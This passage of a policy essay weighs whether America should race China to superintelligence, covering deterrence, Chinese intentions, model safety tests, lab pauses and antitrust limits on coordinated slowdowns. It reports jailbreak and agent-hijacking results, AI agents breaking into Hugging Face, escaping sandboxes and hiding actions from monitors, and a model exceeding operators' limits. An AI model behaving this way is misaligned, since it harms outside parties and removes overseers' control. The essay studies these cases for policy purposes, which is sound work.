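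Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. An enemy could send decoys, or missiles that change course at random. It could put nuclear weapons on underwater drones, or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. Fearon admits that some imaginable AI abilities would defeat all of this, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if we assume AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it makes little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with it either.

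Fearon argues convincingly that a disarming strike would be a terrible gamble, but he is less convincing on timing. Moving submarines, building decoys and rewiring command systems could take years, and if AI progress became ten times faster, the leader might have a large advantage before its rival had finished. Fearon replies that production and training would delay the leader too. That delay would help the defender if it started early. It also means countries worried about being second could gain some security now by protecting their nuclear forces, whether or not they win the race. But some countermeasures carry their own risks, such as missiles that need no contact after launch but can't be called back.

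Deterrence also doesn't protect everything a country cares about. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country take territory its rival doesn't consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as almost totally disempowered if it stopped being a great power, even if it weren't conquered and the Communist Party stayed in charge. A second-place country could lose its great-power status through economic decline alone, and it would be hard to threaten nuclear war over a falling share of world output.

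Fearon writes only about what states can do to each other, which is his argument's most important limit when it comes to human survival. He says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own aims. A submarine in Lake Baikal that may deter an American president wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't care whether any cities survive.

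## What China is aiming for and how careful it is

The case for hurrying assumes that China is hurrying too, and that humanity would be in more danger if China built superintelligence first. If China isn't racing, America will probably come first anyway, and hurrying does little to improve its chances. In the earlier survival sum, the benefit of hurrying, $d(c - a)$, had to be greater than the risk it added, $x$. If $r$ is the chance that China is racing, and hurrying gains America nothing when it isn't, hurrying makes survival more likely only if

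$r\,d\,(c - a) > x$

With the earlier numbers, if there is only a 25% chance that China is racing, the most added risk America could accept falls from two percentage points to half a point.

### What the government wants and what the companies want

China's main AI policy, the AI+ initiative, aims to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The State Council set it out in August 2025, with targets for the usage rate of new smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with good, cheap and widely available models, without having the most advanced ones.

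Some Chinese companies want more than that. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has told interviewers that the company is trying to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Such statements attract engineers and investors, but so do similar statements by American executives, and people generally believe those.

A company could build superintelligence without its government planning it. But Chinese developers are short of chips, so their chances depend heavily on whether the government helps them. The government's AI+ initiative may even slow them down, since chips that are busy answering questions for hospitals and factories can't be used to train more powerful models.

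China's state spending doesn't settle whether it is aiming for superintelligence. Anthropic puts that spending at tens of billions of dollars for AI and semiconductors together, without saying over how many years. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American output in its peak year, and the same share of China's economy today would be roughly $75 billion. China may be spending much less than that per year, and it would want better chips for its phones, cars and weapons even if it weren't pursuing superintelligence. Two of the big programmes Anthropic mentions, Made in China 2025 and a national chip investment fund, date from the mid-2010s, long before AGI looked close.

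### Two readings of the same country

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public statements or behavior suggest that it wants to get there before America. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also list an October 2025 NBC News report that points the other way, with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence.

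In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares America to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. He thinks the Chinese government takes many of AI's dangers, including job losses, cyberattacks and political instability, more seriously than Washington does. But he doesn't expect Americans' fear of losing control of their own systems to make China slow down.

Anthropic, by contrast, describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and says it already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign companies and police Xinjiang. Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces catch up with America's and then surpass them. The army has bought commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

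These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can want the world's best army and the most complete surveillance without expecting superintelligence or hurrying to build it. Anthropic's examples are good evidence of what China would do with more power, and so of how that power would affect freedom. They are weaker evidence that China's leaders want to hand AI research over to AI as fast as possible, the factor that matters most for loss of control.

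The evidence that China isn't racing has a weakness too, because a secret programme would also look quiet from outside. Suppose China would look this relaxed 30% of the time if it were racing and 90% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance that China is racing from 50% to 25%, which is still too high to ignore.

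Better evidence would come from things that are costly to fake:

| What to watch | If China is racing to superintelligence | If China mainly wants to spread AI |
|---|---|---|
| The best chips | The government concentrates them in a few training projects | Companies use many of them to serve customers |
| The strongest models | Companies keep them secret on government orders | Companies publish or sell them |
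| Foreign chips | The government gets all it can | The government limits purchases to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Leading researchers | They move to guarded sites and stop publishing | They publish and change jobs freely |

The public evidence fits the right-hand column better. Chinese companies still publish strong models, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged them from buying some Nvidia chips that America was willing to sell. The companies have tried hard to get American chips, which suggests they are in more of a hurry than their government. The move towards proprietary models that Anthropic reports could be an early sign of a race, but the motive could also be commercial, as it is for American companies that keep their best models proprietary.

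### Who tells the story of a race

Many Americans are sure that China is racing, even though the evidence seems thin. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim examine why in "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), which one of them summarised for Transformer. They trace the claim of a Chinese race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and set out the policies that technology companies used it to promote.

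Their examples start in 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data. He told them that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than America on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, likewise calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms.

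This shows that companies told the story and often gained from it, but not that they caused the policies, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to spend more on AI. People outside the industry also spread the story. Some of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls had a background in existential risk research, and Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Some people on both sides also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy and is Transformer's main funder.

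AI companies have a commercial interest in warning of a race with China, but the race may still be real. Their interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, which in this case has to come from China. Some people with no AI model to sell also see a race. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

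### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has misjudged its rivals before. After chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists who had fled Europe feared, with good reason, that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Germany had access to uranium and some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Manhattan Project began in earnest that summer. Allied investigators didn't learn how little the Germans had achieved until late 1944, when they found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

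The United States began its atomic bomb project for fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but the project eventually stopped depending on that fear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the weapon on Japan. The project's continuation after its original reason was gone is the part of this history that applies best to AI. Even if Americans found out that China wasn't racing, their companies would still have investors and data centres, and would still be competing with one another.

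Supporters of racing can fairly reply that hurrying was the right decision in 1942, given what the physicists knew. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified the effort. The same reasoning is weaker for AI because the precaution is itself dangerous. An AI built as a precaution could escape human control by acting on its own, a risk that the atomic bomb did not pose. Americans also know much more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about the German programme, since they can download many Chinese models and test them. They know less about the Chinese government's intentions than about these models.

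The missile gap, described earlier, came from overestimating the number of Soviet missiles. *A Race to Extinction*, published in Harvard International Review in 2023, applies the lesson to AI, arguing that the mere perception of a race may push companies and governments to cut corners on safety. The episode also parallels the research on technology companies, in that the US Air Force, which stood to get most of the new missiles, gave much higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy did. That interest alone didn't prove the Air Force wrong, but satellite photographs showed that its estimates were too high.

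Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't reveal China's intentions. China is also a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in long-range missiles in 1961, since its best models are only months behind America's. The missile gap is therefore a good reason not to assume that China is racing to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China couldn't compete if it tried. The Soviet Union went on to build many missiles and had caught up by about 1970. Rendall and colleagues worry that the American story of a race could similarly push China into one it hasn't yet joined.

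In both of these cases, people overestimated the threat, but sometimes they underestimate it. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The test took place in August 1949.

### How Chinese models do in safety tests

The premise about danger is easier to check, at least for misuse. The most quoted figure comes from CAISI, an American government body, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the hijacked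 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The results therefore don't reflect the effect of any filters that DeepSeek adds for its own customers. That seems a fair way to test an open-weight model, because a criminal could run it the same way.

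But the comparison partly measures openness rather than nationality. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* describes an early 2025 Cisco test in which DeepSeek's R1 failed to block a single harmful prompt. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly, failing 96% of the time, while OpenAI's closed o1-preview failed 26% of the time. Openness probably isn't the whole explanation, since one of CAISI's four American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight. Still, Meta's similar result without the Chinese Communist Party's involvement is a problem for CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, which attributes DeepSeek's weak protections to the Party's desire for speed and influence.

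Newer Chinese models do better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this open-weight model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked its agents, although attacks that CAISI tailored to each model worked better on it than on closed American models. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones and in more detail. It also never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working attack on software but were not openly malicious.

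Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models, with some safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

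Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights anyway. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so even GLM-5.2's good results only measure how hard it is to misuse by prompting alone. Publishing weights is less dangerous while Chinese companies are behind, because defenders have usually had some months to fix their software using stronger American models. If a Chinese company took the lead and still published its weights, attackers everywhere would get the most capable model at the same time as defenders. This is one of the better arguments that keeping China behind makes human survival more likely, though a government that thought it had a decisive weapon would probably not let a company give it away.

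### What developers publish and what the law requires

Testing a finished model doesn't show how careful its developer was while building it. One attempt to measure that care found that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations by 2025. Anthropic adds that none of the 13 had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a company may run tests that it doesn't publish.

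Chinese developers' promises are also a poor guide to how careful they are. Singer (2025) described a surprising consensus on safety among leading American and Chinese developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* later found that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that American developers test rigorously and document the results, while Chinese developers "do neither". He also complains that outside testers have been too easy on China. The British institute had published extensively on American models before Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to get its own assessment, so Chinese systems may have faults that nobody has looked for.

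Chinese officials talk about the largest risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of the country's seven most senior leaders warned at Davos in early 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI. The next month, Chinese institutions launched an association that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to China's main AI regulator. The report refers to uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival, and proposes emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models.

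Binding rules have not kept up with this. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the change creates no new obligations for developers. China is adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. Companies seem able to deliver what the state insists on. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. If the government made companies treat help with bioweapons as seriously as political dissent, Chinese models might quickly become safer, at least until someone stripped the safeguards from published weights.

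Chinese safety research is also growing. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and published test results alongside it. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), most of them at Chinese institutions, built a test in Chinese and English for unsafe output from DeepSeek's models. CAICT, a government-linked institute, has run regular AI safety tests since 2024, but those highlighted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) deal mostly with the security of products such as smartphones and coding tools.

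Very little of this evidence is about loss of control, where carelessness could kill everyone. A model that refuses to help a terrorist may still pursue aims of its own. American companies' models score better on jailbreak tests, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the group's monitoring of frontier models in early 2026 found safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

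The tests support only the vague claim that Chinese developers take less care over misuse and may also take less care over control. The 86-point difference between DeepSeek and the American models doesn't measure how much likelier a Chinese victory is to end in extinction. In the earlier example, where racing added five points of risk, a Chinese victory had to be at least 25 points likelier than an American one to end in extinction to justify racing, and the tests don't come close to establishing a difference that large.

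American export controls could make Chinese developers less careful. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists safety evaluation among the work for which Chinese developers lack advanced chips. A company that has to choose between training its next model and testing its last one will often choose training. Export controls may delay such a company by several months and still leave it more dangerous by the time it reaches the same capabilities.

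## Whether a lead is spent on safety

Even if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, an American lead gives humanity extra time only if Americans are willing to give up some of that lead. The actions of the companies and the White House in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how willing they are.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic once had a rule that did roughly what the lead-time argument requires. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safety and security measures that each level of AI capability would need. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those measures in place before its models reached the next level. The promise applied no matter how far Anthropic was ahead of or behind its competitors.

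Anthropic dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by someone who had pushed for the change, argues that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But the writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

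The new condition turns the lead-time argument into company policy, except that the competitor doesn't have to be Chinese. A company that slows down only when it is well ahead of everyone will rarely slow down if another American company is close behind.

OpenAI also has a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that adjusting didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

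These conditions do constrain OpenAI, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They are also easiest to meet when a competitor has been reckless. If a rival's model already helps anyone break into computer networks, a second model with weak safeguards adds less risk than the first did. OpenAI could then weaken its own safeguards without breaking its rule.

Anthropic has also set a small precedent for dropping an inconvenient promise. In 2023 it said that it would define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections after defining the fourth level only in part. It had set the capability thresholds but not the detailed tests that would warn of them. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and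 that it had changed the system in October 2024. The missing definition probably made Claude Opus 4 no more dangerous, but it shows how easily a company can rewrite a voluntary rule before the rule constrains it.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies did slow down after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards while it is still in development. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August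 according to OpenAI.

Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the decision to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security targets before it could go back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) sums up the measures taken by Anthropic and a second company by saying that "neither is stopping".

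OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape its closed research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and communicated with one another across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

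That pause seems to have led to real safety work, but outside reviewers had also found problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

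OpenAI also held back a product. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its operators' limits in internal tests. Cancelling a release costs revenue but doesn't necessarily slow development of the next model.

Neither company cited a comfortable lead over China as a reason for these decisions. They stopped because something had gone wrong, and presumably would have had to do much the same whether China was two months or two years behind. This is an encouraging sign that they are willing to react to problems. But OpenAI's two main pauses totaled 25 days, about a seventh of the six months that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have each used as an example of time for safety. Neither pause covered all of the company's work.

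The best evidence that a lead makes a company more patient is probably Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic saw a danger in the model's hacking skills and spent months on the problem. But this is Amodei's own account, and the lead he meant seems to be the company's lead over its competitors. Delaying a release also does little to prevent loss of control inside the company.

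### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

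Anthropic is using the time to move people from capability work to safety, and is training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make the models harder to steal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company has also adopted an experimental rule that, for the first 14 days after training, researchers may use any new frontier model only for work on alignment, security and safety, not for capability research.

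The lead over China did figure in this decision, but mostly as a way to judge how much the decision would give up. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz also takes Amodei to be arguing that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Of all the measures, this decision comes closest to the lead-time argument in practice.

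Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts. The company had already told investors in a 26 October filing that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month to protect the model's weights. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did change its schedule, because a false statement to investors has legal consequences. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress.

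A more serious reason not to make too much of it is that Anthropic, though slower than it could have been, was still going much faster than before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. A company that works twice as fast as last year but stops completely for six weeks still does about 1.8 times as much in the year.

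### The rivals at home

The six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over China. If the nearest American competitor is three months behind, the same delay uses up nearly half of the lead that Anthropic's investors and customers care about.

The main difficulty for the lead-time argument is that American companies also compete with each other. Chip restrictions on China don't make OpenAI wait for Anthropic, so a larger national lead gives a single company little room to be careful unless a law or an agreement also slows its American competitors.

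Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July 2026 statement in which leading AI developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic had published a call for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Next Web notes that the release briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI. Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone, and it gave the model safeguards against dangerous requests, so the release was not hypocritical. But it is what one would expect from a company that wants everyone to slow down but doesn't want to go first.

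Each company would lose much less by delaying jointly than by delaying alone. Suppose three American companies are eight, seven and three months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the leading company stops alone, the next one draws level after a month. If all three stop together for three months, they stay in the same order and the leader is still five months ahead of China. But the weakest of the three has lost its whole lead over China, so it would probably argue for a shorter delay. Companies that all want to slow down could still disagree about how long a delay the country can risk.

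Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports Mark Zuckerberg of Meta's argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That is a reason to think companies don't need to coordinate. The argument works for dangers that customers can see, but less well for an accident during development, when there is no product to refuse. Hugging Face was harmed by OpenAI's agents without having chosen to use them.

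The pledges to admit embedded evaluators are an easier case, because they don't require a company to stop its research. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge in September, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. The Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing part in its own development prompted the pledges. They have no end date, and neither company made them conditional on a lead over China. Even if the evaluators get the access they were promised, they can't give a company more time, because their job is to find out whether it is being careful.

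### The antitrust obstacle

The leading companies could address this by agreeing on a common pace, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover pacing agreements.

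Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, since antitrust economists care more about whether an agreement reduces output than about its declared purpose. He suggests the companies could have developed safety procedures together and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law protects it.

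Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots have filed a proposed class action that may test these views. They claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. They agree that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they object to private companies arranging it among themselves. Fear of losing such a lawsuit could be enough to stop the companies from signing anything specific, even though the filing doesn't prove that they broke the law.

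Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and smaller technology companies are resisting the idea, worried that it would strengthen the largest developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

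Officials seem more relaxed about other kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and suggests it as a model for AI safety. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. But the 2014 statement covers sharing information, and doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may agree on when to train their next models. So companies can probably exchange safety methods without an exemption, but they have most reason to fear making an agreement about training, which is the measure that would turn a national lead into time for safety.

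European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for this. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard could similarly hold back from exceeding it. An exemption would therefore have to let companies agree on a minimum level of caution but not a maximum.

A law that set the pace would avoid most of this, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's plan for 2040 puts international coordination first. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, while Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14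 days. The difference is a fair indication of how much longer a company will wait when its competitors must wait too.

OpenAI answered him the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. A company would have to show that it could handle one level of risk before moving to the next. UA.News' Chinese edition points out that OpenAI didn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those answers, each company has the same reason to keep going.

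### What the White House did with the lead

The federal government could give all American developers the same slack, but Trump rejected a slowdown in September. He offered something else at the end of the month. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page in which the companies agreed to four layers of control:

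- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the other three and receives their reports.

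The Accord came amid rising concern about the safety of AI models and growing calls for regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has no end date, but it is voluntary, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

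Several of these controls would have been useful in July. Watching for agents that break into other systems is the right lesson from Hugging Face, and a board committee may hear about problems that managers would rather keep quiet. The signatories also agreed to meet and set common standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes that sentence and a White House statement that places America at the forefront of a technological revolution.

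None of the signatories promised to slow down, or to stop if an auditor found something alarming. The White House statement presents the American lead as an achievement, and the signatories didn't agree to spend any of it on safety. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. So far the administration has treated the lead as something to extend, which fits the dominance argument much better than the lead-time argument.

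### How much of the lead safety costs

The unwillingness to slow down matters less if safety measures use up little of the lead. Scott Alexander argued that they would in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He starts from America's compute advantage of about ten to one, which he thinks is worth one to two years. He then adds up what safety laws would cost.

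The bills then under discussion in California, New York and Congress mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report the results. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, which run such tests, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for likely later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

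If training costs 2% more, an American company can afford a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. The loss is easier to judge in time. If a tenfold advantage is worth $T$ and each further multiplication of compute by the same factor is worth the same amount of time, then raising costs by a fraction $c$ loses

$t = T \log_{10}(1 + c)$

With $T$ between one and two years, a 2% increase means losing three to six days. Alexander also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. The table includes both cases and, for comparison, his figure for the effect of letting Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China.

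| Change | American advantage in compute afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules that add 10% | 9.1 to 1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten rules that together double training costs | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |
| Sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

Anyone who opposes modest safety rules because of China should therefore be far more worried about chip sales. Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of regulation, including Sacks, worry more about the rules than about the sales. He also thinks that safety rules might help America stay ahead. Better security keeps out Chinese spies as well as preventing AI from escaping, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A rule that prevented a small disaster might spare the industry a much harsher law afterwards.

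His argument is convincing for the laws he had in mind. The calculation assumes that compute mainly determines a model's quality, but the conclusion holds even if the calculation is off by a fairly large amount. ChinaTalk cites a newer estimate in which America's leading companies have 16 times as much compute as China's, which would put them about 13 months ahead if Chinese developers couldn't copy American models. By the same kind of calculation, American companies could move half of their compute to safety work and lose only about three of those months.

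But in 2026 the companies did much more than Alexander's estimate covered. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. If that applied to all of a company's compute, it would cause a delay of one to two months by the formula above. OpenAI also said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, which a percentage of training costs doesn't capture well.

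Alexander leaves out pauses almost entirely because most people who want one want it to include China. That is reasonable for a treaty, but the lead-time argument requires a pause by American companies alone. A complete six-week stop delays a company by six weeks however many chips it has, which is about the same delay as raising the cost of training by 14% to 30%. A six-month stop is equivalent to making training roughly two to three times as expensive. Such a stop would use up most or all of a lead of six to eight months if China kept going at its own pace.

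The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose falls in between. If a company trained two frontier models a year, it would spend four to six months of every year unable to use its newest model to build a better one. It could keep using older models in the meantime, so it would lose less than four to six months of progress. The loss depends on how much each new model speeds up research, and it will grow as AI does more of the work.

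## Whether a bid for dominance leads to war, sabotage or agreement

If American developers stop for six months to check their systems, China gets six more months to react. Besides trying to catch up, a government that expects to lose the race can attack the leader's data centres, sabotage its training runs or offer a deal.

### Why a losing country might attack

Since Thucydides, writers on international politics have blamed wars on one state growing faster than another. Rendall and colleagues add that states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, a practice political scientists call preventive war. The weaker side expects to be even weaker next year, so if it has to fight, it would rather fight now. The stronger side can promise not to abuse its future power, but nobody will be able to enforce that promise later.

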